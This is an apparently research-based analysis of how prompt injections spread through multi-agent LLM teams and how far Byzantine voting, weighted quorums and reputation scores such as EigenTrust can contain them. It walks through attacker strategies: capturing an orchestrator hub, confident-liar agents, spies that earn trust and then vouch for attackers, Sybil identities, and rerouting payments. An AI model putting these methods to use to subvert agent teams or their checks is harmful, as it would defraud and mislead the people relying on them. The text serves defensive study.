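Yang Wang and colleagues derived this threshold for computer viruses in 2003. It replaces the number of contacts in the simpler rule with a measure that also accounts for how well connected those contacts are.

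For a star with 100 leaves, λ = √100 = 10, so the threshold is 0.1. This is because an infection in a star has to alternate between the hub and the leaves. An infected hub infects about 100 × β/δ leaves, and each of those has a chance of about β/δ of reinfecting the hub. The infection sustains itself when 100 × (β/δ)² exceeds 1, or when β/δ exceeds 0.1.

In a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so λ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. A star of 101 agents has a threshold five times lower, although it has 100 links and a ring of the same size has 101. Suppose β is 5% and δ is 20%, a ratio of 0.25. In the ring, an infected agent infects about 0.4 others on average, so the outbreak dies out. In the star, an infected hub infects about 21 leaves before it recovers, and those leaves are very likely to reinfect it.

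Protecting the hub raises the threshold much more than protecting any one leaf:

| Network of 101 agents | λ | Threshold for β/δ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100 | 0.01 |
| Star | 10 | 0.10 |
| Star, one leaf fully protected | 9.95 | 0.10 |
| Star, half the leaves fully protected | 7.07 | 0.14 |
| Star, hub half as easy to infect | 7.07 | 0.14 |
| Star, hub 25 times harder to infect | 2 | 0.50 |
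| Star, hub fully protected | 0 | None |
| Ring | 2 | 0.50 |

Halving the hub's susceptibility raises the threshold as much as fully protecting 50 leaves, but only by about 40%, because the threshold depends on a square root. The hub would have to be 25 times harder to infect for the star to be as resistant as the ring. Modest improvements to an orchestrator therefore do little against an infection well above the threshold.

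The hub is fully protected only if it also doesn't pass on injected text, because an injection that it quotes without following still reaches every leaf. Restricting the hub's messages to a fixed format would help, and Cross recommends that software check the format of each message before another agent reads it.

The threshold describes long-run behaviour in large networks, and agent teams are usually small. In any finite network where agents can recover, the infection eventually disappears because all the agents happen to recover at around the same time. Below the threshold, this happens quickly. Above it, an established infection can last for a very long time, but many outbreaks never become established. For example, with β at 5% and δ at 20%, an infected leaf recovers before infecting the hub about four times in five.

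A short outbreak can still do great damage. If β is 1% and δ is 20%, their ratio is 0.05, which is below the star's threshold, but an infected hub still infects about five of its 100 leaves before it recovers. One of those leaves might be able to pay invoices. A star in the team of six has only five leaves, so its threshold is 0.45, close to a ring's. For a team that small, the likely damage from the first few messages matters more than whether the infection would persist.

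### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that every agent is equally easy to infect. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, the share of meetings that led to infection ranged from zero to more than half, depending on the model and the agent's instructions. A mixed team can therefore be safer or more dangerous than a uniform team with the same average susceptibility. A star network whose hub runs on an immune model is almost fully protected, even if all its leaves are susceptible. Using the immune model in half of the leaves instead raises the threshold only from 0.10 to 0.14.

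It also assumes that infection passes equally easily in both directions, which is unlikely when leaves defer to the hub. Suppose the software wipes every agent after one round, leaves adopt the hub's text half the time, and the hub adopts a leaf's text 2% of the time. On average, an infected hub then infects 50 of its 100 leaves, and those 50 infect the hub once. In a second team, where the chance is 10% in both directions, the hub infects ten leaves, which also infect it once on average. Both teams are exactly at the threshold, but capturing the hub infects five times as many leaves in the first, so the threshold is a poor guide to the value of capturing a trusted agent.

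Agents also rewrite what they pass on, which can stop an infection by removing the instruction to copy. Summaries are especially likely to remove it. In the local copy of Moltbook, unrelated posts and diluted reposts kept the text from spreading beyond the first agent. But in the longer chains, infection rates stayed steady because agents kept the instruction to spread the text even as they dropped its original ideas. A monitor that searches for the original text would miss such a version, which may also no longer do what the attacker wanted.

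Memory is the most serious problem for the formula, which assumes that agents recover at a steady rate. If the injected text is in an agent's identity file, wiping the agent's context only looks like recovery, because the next session starts infected. If nobody cleans the files, the recovery rate δ is zero, and any chance of transmission, however small, will eventually infect every susceptible agent that the text can reach. Files can also spread the infection. The Word documents in Måløy's attack work like contaminated surfaces, which can infect a reader long after the agent that wrote them has stopped running. An accurate contact matrix would have to include the shared notes of the team of six as well as its agents, and cleaning the agents would achieve little without clearing the notes.

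### Infection from a trusted hub

None of these studies measured how much more readily agents pick up self-copying text from an orchestrator than from a peer. Gu and colleagues paired agents at random. Lee and Tiwari did the same in some experiments and had agents pass messages down a line in the others. OpenAI's examples involved one agent at a time. Abedini and colleagues put an attacker at the center of a star-shaped network, but it argued for a wrong answer and did not ask the other agents to repeat its argument.

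The closest test is the arrangement in *Mind Viruses* where the infected agent could reach the team only through one colleague. That colleague was positioned as a hub and proved to be a bottleneck. But it started out uninfected and had no authority over the other agents, which had the same role and took their tasks from the queue, not from a superior.

A direct test would place the same self-copying text in the hub of a star network in some runs and in a leaf in others. It would also compare a hub that assigns the work with one that has the same links but no authority. Researchers would need to count hub-to-leaf and leaf-to-hub infections separately, and check whether the newly infected agents infect others.

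It is hard to predict whether injected text would spread more easily if it came from an orchestrator. Authority may well increase infection, because subagents usually follow their orchestrator's instructions, and in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments agents were harder to infect when they trusted the channel less. But an orchestrator normally sends short assignments, so a long text that asks each reader to copy it into its own instructions would look out of place.

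## What Byzantine fault tolerance can and cannot guarantee

A compromised orchestrator is dangerous largely because the other agents act on its word alone. The agents could instead make important decisions by vote, so that an attacker would have to capture several of them. Computer scientists worked out around 1980 how many participants in such a vote can fail before it becomes unreliable. Their results cover even Byzantine faults, the worst kind, in which a participant may do anything, including telling different peers different things.

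Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, presented the question as a story because Lamport thought a story would attract attention to it. Generals camped around an enemy city can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. They need a procedure that guarantees two things:

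1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

In a team of agents, the commander can be any agent with something to tell the others, such as an orchestrator with an instruction or a reviewer with a vote. To hold a vote, the team runs the procedure once for each voter. Otherwise a traitor could tell some agents it voted yes and others it voted no, and honest agents would count different totals.

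### Why three agents are too few and four are enough

Suppose an orchestrator tells a coder and a finance agent whether to accept a supplier, and the two compare the instructions they received. The coder received "accept", but the finance agent reports receiving "reject". Either the finance agent is lying or the orchestrator told them different things. If the finance agent is lying, the coder must accept, because an honest orchestrator told it to. The coder receives the same messages in both cases and can't tell them apart, so it must always accept when the orchestrator tells it to.

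By the same reasoning, the finance agent must always reject when the orchestrator tells it to, whatever the coder reports. A lying orchestrator can therefore make one honest agent accept and the other reject. More rounds of messages don't help, because a lying agent can keep its false messages consistent from one round to the next.

Adding a reviewer solves the problem. The orchestrator sends its decision to all three agents, each passes on what it heard to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three reports it now has. If the finance agent lies, the coder has "accept" from both the orchestrator and the reviewer and a false "reject" from the finance agent, so it accepts, and so does the reviewer. If the orchestrator lies, the other three are honest and all have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

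In general, n agents can tolerate m traitors only if n is at least 3m + 1, so fewer than one third can be traitors. Lamport and colleagues prove this by reducing larger groups to the case of three agents, which can't tolerate even one traitor. If nine agents could tolerate three traitors, then three agents could tolerate one, because each of the three could simulate three of the nine.

The procedure in "The Byzantine Generals Problem" for tolerating the largest possible number of traitors takes m + 1 rounds of messages, where m is the number of traitors. Four agents with one traitor need nine messages, and seven agents with two traitors need 156. Ordinary computers can exchange that many messages quickly, but language models are slow because they have to read and write each one.

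### What signatures change

If the orchestrator signs its messages cryptographically, three agents are enough to tolerate one faulty agent. If the orchestrator signs both "accept" and "reject", the coder and the finance agent detect the conflict when they exchange the messages they received. Both then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as rejecting the supplier. With signatures, the procedure works for any number of faulty agents.

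Signatures only ensure that honest agents count the same votes. Traitors still win if they cast most of them, so a vote on what to do needs an honest majority. The signed procedure also needs a known limit on how long a message can take, so that an agent knows when to stop waiting. Systems designed for unpredictable delays need more than two thirds of their members to be honest, even with signatures. Language-model agents can take anywhere from seconds to hours to respond, so this stricter requirement often still applies to them.

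Neither version stops the simplest attack through a trusted agent. A compromised orchestrator can sign the same false account number for every agent, and the team will agree to pay the attacker. Both of the generals' conditions still hold, because all honest agents act on the same message. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution ensures only that every processor uses the same value. For a missile defence system, they recommend several separate radars. For a supplier's account number, the equivalent would be a source other than the supplier's web page.

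### Why a star network cannot protect itself from its hub

The one-third bound assumes that every pair of agents can communicate directly. For other networks, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites a second condition, that the number of traitors must be less than κ/2, where κ is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. Removing the hub splits a star network, so κ is 1 and the network can't tolerate even one traitor.

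Signatures protect a star network against traitorous leaves, but not against a traitorous hub. All messages between leaves pass through the hub, so if it is compromised, the honest leaves can't discover that it has told them different things. The team of six therefore can't use voting to protect itself from its orchestrator until the other agents can communicate without it. The calculations below assume that all six can write to each other directly.

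### Counting weight instead of agents

Some teams give certain agents' votes more weight. *Swiper* (2023) explains that many voting protocols can be adapted to this by requiring a fraction of the total weight instead of the same fraction of participants, although protocols that rely on more than vote counting may need further changes.

Let W be the total voting weight, F the weight held by faulty agents and Q the weight needed to approve a decision. The team must satisfy two requirements.

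**No contradictory decisions.** Any two groups that each have weight Q share members with a combined weight of at least 2Q − W. If all the shared members were faulty, they could help one group approve a decision and the other approve its opposite. So 2Q − W must be greater than F.

Faulty agents may refuse to vote, so the honest agents must be able to reach Q without them. Q can therefore be at most W − F.

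Substituting the largest allowed Q into the first requirement gives 2(W − F) − W > F, or

F < W/3

With equal weights, this is the same as the generals' bound. With unequal weights, the guarantee depends on how much weight the faulty agents hold rather than how many there are, so a single agent with a third or more of the weight can break it. *Robust and Automated Reconfiguration of Byzantine Wide-Area Replication* (2026) uses the worst case, in which the faulty members are the ones with the most weight.

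Suppose the orchestrator in the team of six has a weight of five and the other agents have one each. The total is ten, so the faulty weight must be at most three. The team can survive the capture of any three of the five ordinary agents, but not the capture of the orchestrator. No approval threshold fixes this:

| Weight needed for approval | Can a compromised orchestrator get contradictory decisions approved? | Can the other five decide without it? |
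|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes, alone | Yes |
| 6 | Yes, with one honest agent's vote for each decision | No |
| 7 | Yes, with two honest agents' votes for each decision | No |
| 8 to 10 | No | No |

A two-thirds rule requires seven votes here. The orchestrator, which has five, could tell the coder and the reviewer that the team is choosing one supplier, and tell the finance agent and the memory keeper that it is choosing another. Each pair adds two votes to the orchestrator's five, so both decisions pass. Requiring eight votes prevents this because any two approving groups would share an honest agent, but the orchestrator can still block all decisions by not voting.

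The team could tolerate the orchestrator's capture only if the orchestrator's weight were below 2.5. With a weight of two, it would hold two sevenths of the total. If it kept its weight of five, the team would need at least eleven other agents. If all six agents had one vote each, the team could tolerate the capture of any one of them, including the orchestrator.

Requiring only a simple majority doesn't help. For systems that decide this way, *How Hard is Asynchronous Weight Reassignment?* (2023) requires the f heaviest members to hold less than half the total weight, where f is the number of members that may fail. An orchestrator with five of ten votes fails this looser test too. Designs that adjust weights according to each agent's record could therefore exceed either limit without anyone intending it.

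An agent can also have more influence than its single vote. Suppose an orchestrator and five other agents have one vote each, but three of the five always vote as the orchestrator recommends. An attacker who captures the orchestrator then controls four of the six votes. To check whether the bound holds, a developer therefore has to measure how much agents defer to one another as well as count votes.

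### When one injection captures several agents

Researchers disagree about whether the classical theory assumes that participants fail independently. According to *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), it does. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) states more accurately that the guarantees require only a limit on how many participants are faulty, whatever the reason. Independence matters when a developer has to show that the limit is realistic.

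Suppose each of seven agents has a 5% chance of following an injection on a certain page. Seven agents can tolerate two faults. If the agents respond independently, the chance that three or more follow the injection is about 0.4%. If they are copies of one model that respond identically, the chance is 5%, the same as for a single agent, no matter how many copies are added.

The weighted bound can apply to models as well as agents. If an injection may capture every copy of a model, the agents running any one model should together hold less than a third of the votes. Seven agents with equal votes would need at least four models, with no more than two agents on each.

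Different models may still share a weakness. Gray Swan's injection test, for instance, consists of attacks that worked across many models. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) compares using different models to N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that their mistakes will differ, but experiments showed that separate development did not guarantee independent faults. Agents with different names, providers or instructions may likewise share training data, documents or tools.

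Agents can also all be wrong when none is compromised. If seven honest agents check a supplier's account number against the same false page, they will all agree on the attacker's account. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* proposes grouping agents by the evidence their judgements depend on, much as data centres avoid storing every copy of a file on machines that share a power supply. If a third or more of the votes depend on one page, that page can break the guarantee just as an agent with that much voting weight can.

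### When the number of faults grows

The bound also assumes that the number of faulty agents stays within the limit until the agents decide. A self-copying injection can break this assumption. In a team of seven that tolerates two faults, one infected agent can exceed the limit by infecting two others. The messages agents exchange to reach agreement may carry the infection, so extra rounds of voting can make the team less safe. Restricting votes to fixed options, such as "accept" or "reject", would remove most of that risk.

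### When honest agents give different answers

Voting is simplest when honest participants produce identical outputs, as ordinary processors do when they run the same program on the same data. Honest language model agents often produce different outputs. They may recommend the same supplier in different words, or make different but equally good changes to a program, and these would register as disagreements in a simple count.

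*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) is part of the research on agreement between answers that are not identical. When the answers are text, something has to judge whether they mean the same thing. If a language model makes that judgment, an attacker can try to mislead it as well.

Accepting approximate agreement doesn't relax the one-third limit. Lamport and colleagues show that even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, more than two thirds of them must be loyal.

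### Whether language models can agree at all

Agreement can be hard for language models even without attackers. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a deliberately easy task. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group had to agree on any one of those numbers within 50 rounds. The agents could see one another's proposals and reasons, and none had a stake in which number was chosen. The game ended early if two thirds of the agents voted to stop.

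Only 41.6% of 600 runs without attackers ended in valid agreement. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Mentioning that malicious agents might be present reduced the larger model's success from 75.4% to 59.1%, so a general warning to be suspicious can make agreement less likely.

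The researchers then added between one and four attackers to eight honest agents. Even one attacker sharply reduced the success rate, mostly because the group ran out of time. The attackers rarely got the group to stop on an invalid result. With four attackers, the stopping rule gave them considerable power because all eight honest agents had to vote to stop. The attackers were weaker than true Byzantine agents because they had to send the same message to everyone.

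Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. In theory, a suitable procedure can guarantee agreement in such a group with up to seven attackers, but the agents often failed with far fewer. These failures are consistent with the theory, which establishes only that a reliable procedure exists, because language models told to cooperate won't necessarily invent it.

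The researchers then added a classical procedure in ordinary software. Before an agent saw the other agents' numbers, the software removed the B highest and the B lowest, where B is the number of attackers. Any attacker's number above all the honest ones must be among the B highest, and any below them all must be among the B lowest, so every remaining number lies within the honest range. Agreement rose to almost 100%. In one set of ten trials with two attackers, it rose from 10% to 100%.

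The filter also worked when the researchers set it to expect six attackers but there were only four, two or none. This is useful because developers rarely know the true number. The filter still worked when the number of attackers exceeded the theoretical limit. Anand and Pappas explain that beyond this limit some attacker could defeat the procedure, though a given attacker may not. The attackers they tested didn't know the filter existed and pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes.

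Trimming also requires answers that have a meaningful order. It could protect a team estimating a fair price, but discarding the highest and lowest account numbers makes no sense.

### Six malicious agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most striking claim of tolerance above one third, reporting that a group of seven agents can give correct answers when six are malicious. Its method, CP-WBFT, weights answers by confidence. Each agent first adopts the answer of any more confident neighbour. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

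The researchers measured confidence in two ways. They asked the agent for a number, and they used a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right. With the classifier, the group chose the right answer every time in every network tested. With self-reported confidence, it did so 90% to 100% of the time on mathematics, but only 20% to 40% of the time on questions about whether a request was safe to answer.

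The "malicious" agents were weaker models with ordinary instructions to be helpful, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside a stronger GPT-4o mini, and not attackers in the usual sense. The researchers picked only ten questions per subject, choosing ones that the stronger model tended to answer correctly and the weaker one did not. Even so, in an initial mathematics test, agents gave the right answer 63% to 71% of the time before exchanging any messages. Only one of the seven agents was a strong model, so the "malicious" ones must have been right more than half the time.

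The study shows that a good confidence measure can pick out one strong model among six weak ones. This helps against honest mistakes, but the study provides little evidence about whether it would work against an agent trying to mislead the group.

### An attacker that claims to be certain

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested CP-WBFT against an agent that gave wrong answers and always reported a confidence of 1.0, in effect declaring itself the most trustworthy member of the group. They compared CP-WBFT with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each recipient scores its neighbours' answers itself. The recipient discards up to F answers that score lower than its own, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours it should withstand, and then reconsiders its answer using the rest.

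The first three tests below had four strong agents, two weaker honest agents and one attacker. The last test had four strong agents and three attackers. The figures are the share of the strong agents' answers that were correct before and after six rounds in a fully connected network.

| Questions | Strong agents | With self-reported confidence | With recipients' own checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
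| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, a mathematics contest | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The last row is notable because three of the seven agents (43%) were attackers, well above one third. But the four strong agents started with every answer right, so a simple majority vote, or ignoring all messages, would have scored 100%. SAC limited the damage from talking to attackers, but the discussion still brought no benefit. SAC did better with smaller open-weight models on 500 mathematics problems, where weak agents in the fully connected network improved from 42% to 55% and strong ones from 68% to 72%.

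SAC also requires that, for any two separate groups of agents in the network, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Information can then still spread after every agent has discarded F messages. Each agent therefore needs at least F + 1 neighbours. A leaf in a star network has only one, so a star fails the condition even when F is 1.

With these checks, seven agents need 91 model calls for six rounds, compared with seven for answering alone. The checks also depend on the recipient's judgement, and Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong. Prompt injection adds a risk that their tests didn't cover. The recipient has to read a message to score it, and the message could tell it to award a high score.

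The results also don't show whether a measure of internal confidence would resist injection. An attacker can easily make an agent write "1.0" as its confidence, but the firm, which runs the model, can still read its internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained their classifier to recognise wrong answers, and nobody has shown that it would recognise an agent following an injection.

### Voting without a leader

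Many systems have one agent propose an answer and the others vote on it, which makes the proposer an obvious target. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system without a proposer. Several workers answer a question independently, and several evaluators score every answer on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. Each evaluator combines all the evaluators' scores and picks the best answer.

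The evaluators combine the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. A minority of extreme scores has only a limited effect on it, whereas a single extreme score can shift an average by any amount.

In a test on one question, researchers added malicious evaluators to a group of eight honest ones. The malicious evaluators gave full marks to a bad answer and none to the others. The system chose a right answer with up to six malicious evaluators out of fourteen (43%), but chose the bad answer with seven out of fifteen. It could tolerate more than one third being malicious partly because its agents sign their messages and it assumes a known limit on message delays. Under these conditions, an honest majority can be enough.

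The bad answer was also easy to recognise, because the researchers had inserted advertisements and altered its numbers. Ordinary answers were harder to judge. The honest evaluators helped give one wrong answer a combined score of 83 and one right answer only 56. On 100 other questions, DecentLLMs was right 71% of the time, compared with 64% for a two-thirds vote on a leader's proposal. However, Jo and Park did not run a leader-based system and instead assumed how good its accepted proposals would be.

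### How checking changes the limit

In the generals' problem, a lieutenant can't tell from an order whether it is right, because "attack" and "retreat" are equally plausible. The lieutenant can only compare reports of what the commander said. But if recipients can check an answer themselves, one honest agent may be enough.

Suppose a team wants two numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. If one agent proposes 83 and 97, any other agent can multiply them and accept the answer, even if a hundred compromised agents object, so the team doesn't need to know which agents are honest. Similarly, in the tests by Lee and colleagues, the attackers gave wrong answers to problems that the honest agents could often solve, so the honest agents could often check those answers themselves.

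This explains how systems in experiments can tolerate more than one third faulty agents without contradicting the theorem. The results apply to tasks where an agent can check the answer itself, for example by running a program against a test or redoing a calculation. An agent can't tell from an account number alone whether the account belongs to the right supplier. It needs another source for that, and without one the team must again rely on counting votes.

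The experiments also used attackers with simple, fixed strategies. *Persuasion from Within* (2026), a study of insider attacks on debate and on a number-agreement game, describes earlier attacks on such systems as mostly external or static. An insider that learns what persuades the other agents could be much harder to resist.

### Why position seemed not to matter

Zheng and colleagues conclude that their groups stay reliable even when faulty agents hold central positions, but in the opinion experiments by Abedini and colleagues, an attacker at the hub was far more effective than one at a leaf. The findings differ largely because the two studies defined success differently. The table gives Zheng and colleagues' results with the classifier, which were the same for mathematics and safety questions.

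| Where the one strong agent was | Group's chosen answer right | Individual agents right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| In a fully connected group | 100% | 100% |
| At the hub of a star | 100% | 100% |
| In a chain | 100% | 43% |
| At a leaf of a star | 100% | 29% |

When the strong agent was at a leaf, only two of the seven agents reached the right answer. These were probably the strong agent and the hub, which would have adopted the strong agent's more confident answer. The other five leaves could see only the hub, and the figures suggest they never received its corrected answer. The group's answer was still right because the final step compared the confidence of all seven agents, wherever they were in the network.

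An agent's position also affected the group's answer when the researchers didn't use confidence scores. On the safety questions, groups connected in a star were right 90% of the time with the strong model at the hub and 10% with a weak one. On mathematics, where weak agents were often right, the figures were 90% and 80%.

The relevant measure depends on how the team acts. If the finance agent pays based on its own conclusion, the last column of the table matters, and capturing the hub is valuable to an attacker. If the team acts only on a final count of all the agents' answers, an agent's place in the network matters much less, but whatever does the counting can decide the outcome. In this experiment, the counter was an ordinary program that injected text could not influence, but many agent teams leave the counting to the orchestrator.

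## Reputation scores and how attackers earn them

When agents can't check an answer themselves, they can give more weight to agents with a good record. A reputation score turns each agent's record into a number that determines how much the others trust it. In the team of six, for example, the orchestrator might install any change that a highly rated reviewer approves, but ask a person to confirm approvals from a reviewer with a lower score.

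A score can come from other agents' ratings, as on an online marketplace where buyers rate sellers, or from behaviour that the system's owner observes, such as answers to test questions. Ratings can cover work for which nobody has an answer key, but a compromised agent can lie in them. Observed behaviour is harder to fake, but someone has to know what the right behaviour was. Attackers can earn high scores under either system. An attacker who captures an agent through prompt injection gets the agent's existing score without having to earn it.

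### Scores from ratings

The best-known method of scoring reputation comes from the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, where many of the files were fake. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed scoring each member of a network by the ratings it received, giving more weight to ratings from high-scoring members.

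To rate agent j, agent i subtracts its bad experiences with j from its good ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides by the total for all the agents it has rated, so that its ratings add up to 1. If c_ij is the resulting rating, the scores t satisfy

t_j = (1 − a) Σ_i c_ij t_i + a p_j

The sum is the trust that agent j receives through ratings. When a = 0, this is the equation that gave each agent's share of the final opinion in DeGroot's model, with ratings in place of trust weights. The last term gives a fixed share of all trust, a, to a few pre-trusted agents that the system's owner chooses. Agent j's portion of that share is p_j, which is zero if j is not pre-trusted.

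An agent's score is the share of time an imaginary inspector spends with it while walking from agent to agent. At each step, the inspector usually follows one of the current agent's ratings, but with probability a (the restart weight) goes back to a pre-trusted agent. These restarts keep the inspector from getting stuck in a group of agents that rate only one another. They also ensure that a group no outside agent has rated scores zero, however highly its members rate each other.

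### A case with four agents

Suppose A is pre-trusted and the restart weight is 0.15. A rates B and C equally, B and C rate only A, and no agent rates M, which an attacker controls. The attacker then captures A or B and makes the captured agent and M rate only each other.

| Situation | A | B | C | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capture | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Attacker captures A | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
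| Attacker captures B | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Capturing A raises M's score from 0 to 0.46 and reduces B's and C's scores to 0, although neither did anything wrong. Capturing B, which is not pre-trusted, still gives M a score of 0.31, higher than A's. The inspector still reaches B through A's rating, then alternates between B and M until the next restart, which takes about seven steps on average.

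The two captures differ more in how the honest agents can recover. If the attacker holds B, A can stop rating B once it discovers the problem, and the scores of both B and M fall to zero. If the attacker holds A, B and C can withdraw their ratings of A and rate only each other, but no score changes, because their own scores are zero and their ratings carry no weight. Only the owner can fix this, by replacing A on the pre-trusted list.

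A larger restart weight mostly shifts the risk towards A. At a weight of 0.5, half of all trust comes straight from the owner's list. Capturing B then gives M only 0.10, but capturing A still gives it 0.33. Kamvar and colleagues warn that no pre-trusted member should belong to a malicious group, and they suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. That advice assumes that members who start out trustworthy will stay trustworthy. With prompt injection, an agent can start working for an attacker after reading one page, and a short list makes each agent on it more valuable to an attacker.

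Using such scores as voting weights is also risky. Jo and Park describe an earlier system, Trusted MultiLLMN, that replaces equal votes with votes weighted by reputation. If the four agents above voted with their EigenTrust scores as weights, A would hold 54% of the votes before any attack, well above the one-third limit for weighted voting.

### Earning a score by behaving well

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulated file-sharing networks with three pre-trusted members. When 40% of members sent only fake files and rated one another highly, about 87% of downloads were fake if members ignored the reputation scores, and about 10% if they used them. Honest members' mistakes alone would make around 5% of downloads fake.

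Attackers did better when they sometimes behaved well. In a network where about a quarter of the members were malicious, they did the most damage by sending genuine files half the time, which made 28% of downloads fake. They needed fewer genuine files when they divided the work. Some attackers, which the researchers call spies, sent only genuine files and used the scores they earned to vouch for others that sent only fakes. To get 5,000 fake files downloaded this way, the attackers had to supply about 400 genuine ones, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker mixed the two. The spies can't be identified by the files they send, because all of those files are genuine. A compromised reviewer in an agent team could work the same way, by judging code honestly while giving top ratings to an attacker's agent.

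The paper also describes an attacker that gets past EigenTrust by sending a virus only once in every hundred files. Its 99 good experiences and one bad one give it a rating of 98 before normalisation, compared with 100 for a flawless member. Kamvar and colleagues could treat this as minor because people mostly used these networks to share music and films, which can't damage a computer the way a program can. But if a finance agent pays 99 invoices correctly and sends the hundredth payment to an attacker, that one failure may matter more than the rest of its record.

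Subtracting bad experiences from good ones also favours busy agents. An agent that gets 600 jobs right and 400 wrong has a rating of 200, while a newcomer with ten perfect jobs has a rating of 10. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman (2007) criticises EigenTrust for this bias, which tends to select experienced partners who are not necessarily more trustworthy. In a star network, the orchestrator deals with every other agent, so it would collect ratings faster than any of them.

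Always choosing the highest-scoring agent can make this worse. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest members who always downloaded from the highest-scoring member that had the file. In each run, a different member soon handled most of the requests it could answer, which raised its score further. When members instead chose at random in proportion to the scores, the busiest one handled only 8% of downloads, and the scores kept out fake files just as well. A team that always consults its top-rated agent may therefore create a highly trusted target without gaining any accuracy.

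### Fake identities

In a Sybil attack, an attacker joins a network under many names and uses them to rate itself. In Traupman's simulated marketplace, one fake identity measurably raised an attacker's EigenTrust score, and 50 fake identities more than doubled it. Attackers can also give the fakes a good reputation, cheat with them, and discard each one when its score drops. Fakes created by a pre-trusted member scored nine times as high on average as those created by an ordinary member, and the pre-trusted member lost only about 5% of its own score.

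Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric scoring system can stop attackers from improving their rank with fake identities. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on which agents gave them. An attacker could build a complete copy of the network out of fake identities, with the same ratings between them. A symmetric system can't distinguish the copy from the original, so the fake version of the top-rated agent ties with the real one. According to Loiseau's 2016 lecture slides, *Network Economics*, no symmetric system can stop attackers from improving their rank even if each may add only one fake identity.

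Traupman applies the theorem to EigenTrust because its pre-trusted list is the same for every user. But strictly speaking, the list breaks the symmetry, because the copied agents would not be on it and would score zero. The simulations are better evidence that EigenTrust is vulnerable.

The usual alternative is for each agent to calculate scores from its own point of view. One such method, max-flow, treats ratings as pipes of different widths. An agent's score is the amount of trust that can flow through these pipes to it from the agent doing the calculation. Fake identities can't raise the attacker's score because they don't widen the pipes that lead from honest agents to the attacker. The attacker may still move up the ranking by cutting off trust that flows through it to others.

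Capping each identity's score also doesn't cap the attacker's total. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that under max-flow, many fake identities can each score no higher than the attacker and still together obtain far more from the network than the attacker contributed.

The protocol in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* instead limits the damage that each malicious member can do. It guarantees that an honest member's worst-case losses grow more slowly than the number of interactions, regardless of how many members there are, so the average loss per interaction shrinks over time. This guarantee suits a community that exchanges many small favours better than a firm that pays a few large invoices.

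Fake identities can be a problem even for a firm that chooses its own agents. Some orchestrators can start as many subagents as they like, and if the subagents' ratings count, a compromised orchestrator can create subagents to rate it highly. The firm could prevent this by counting an orchestrator and all its subagents as one rater. Open networks, where agents from many firms meet, have no such simple fix. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making newcomers solve a puzzle that computers can't, but this would also exclude honest AI agents.

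Members with bad reputations can also leave and return under new names. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2007) call this whitewashing in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*. A firm might accidentally do the same by replacing a compromised agent with a fresh copy of the same model, which has a clean record but is just as susceptible to the injection.

### Scores from observed behaviour

Abedini and colleagues tested scores based on observed behaviour in experiments on multiple-choice questions, where one agent defended a wrong answer. A central program compared each agent's first answer, given before it heard from its peers, with the correct answer. The program then attached a trust score to each message the agent sent. The researchers instructed recipients to rank their peers by score, add up the scores behind each option, and follow the high-trust consensus over a simple majority. Agents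 could not see or change their own scores.

The researchers tried three versions:

- **Frozen scores:** agents first answered ten warm-up questions. Each agent's score was the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gave a score of 0.64, and the score never changed afterwards.
- **Updated scores:** every agent started at 0.5, and the program adjusted the scores after checking a random fifth of the real questions.
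- **Both:** scores started from the warm-up and then changed through the random checks.

The experiments also included an adaptive attacker, which answered the warm-up questions correctly and then began defending wrong answers. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three positions in the network and both sets of questions.

| Model | No scores | Updated scores | Frozen scores | Frozen scores, adaptive attacker | Both, adaptive attacker |
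|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
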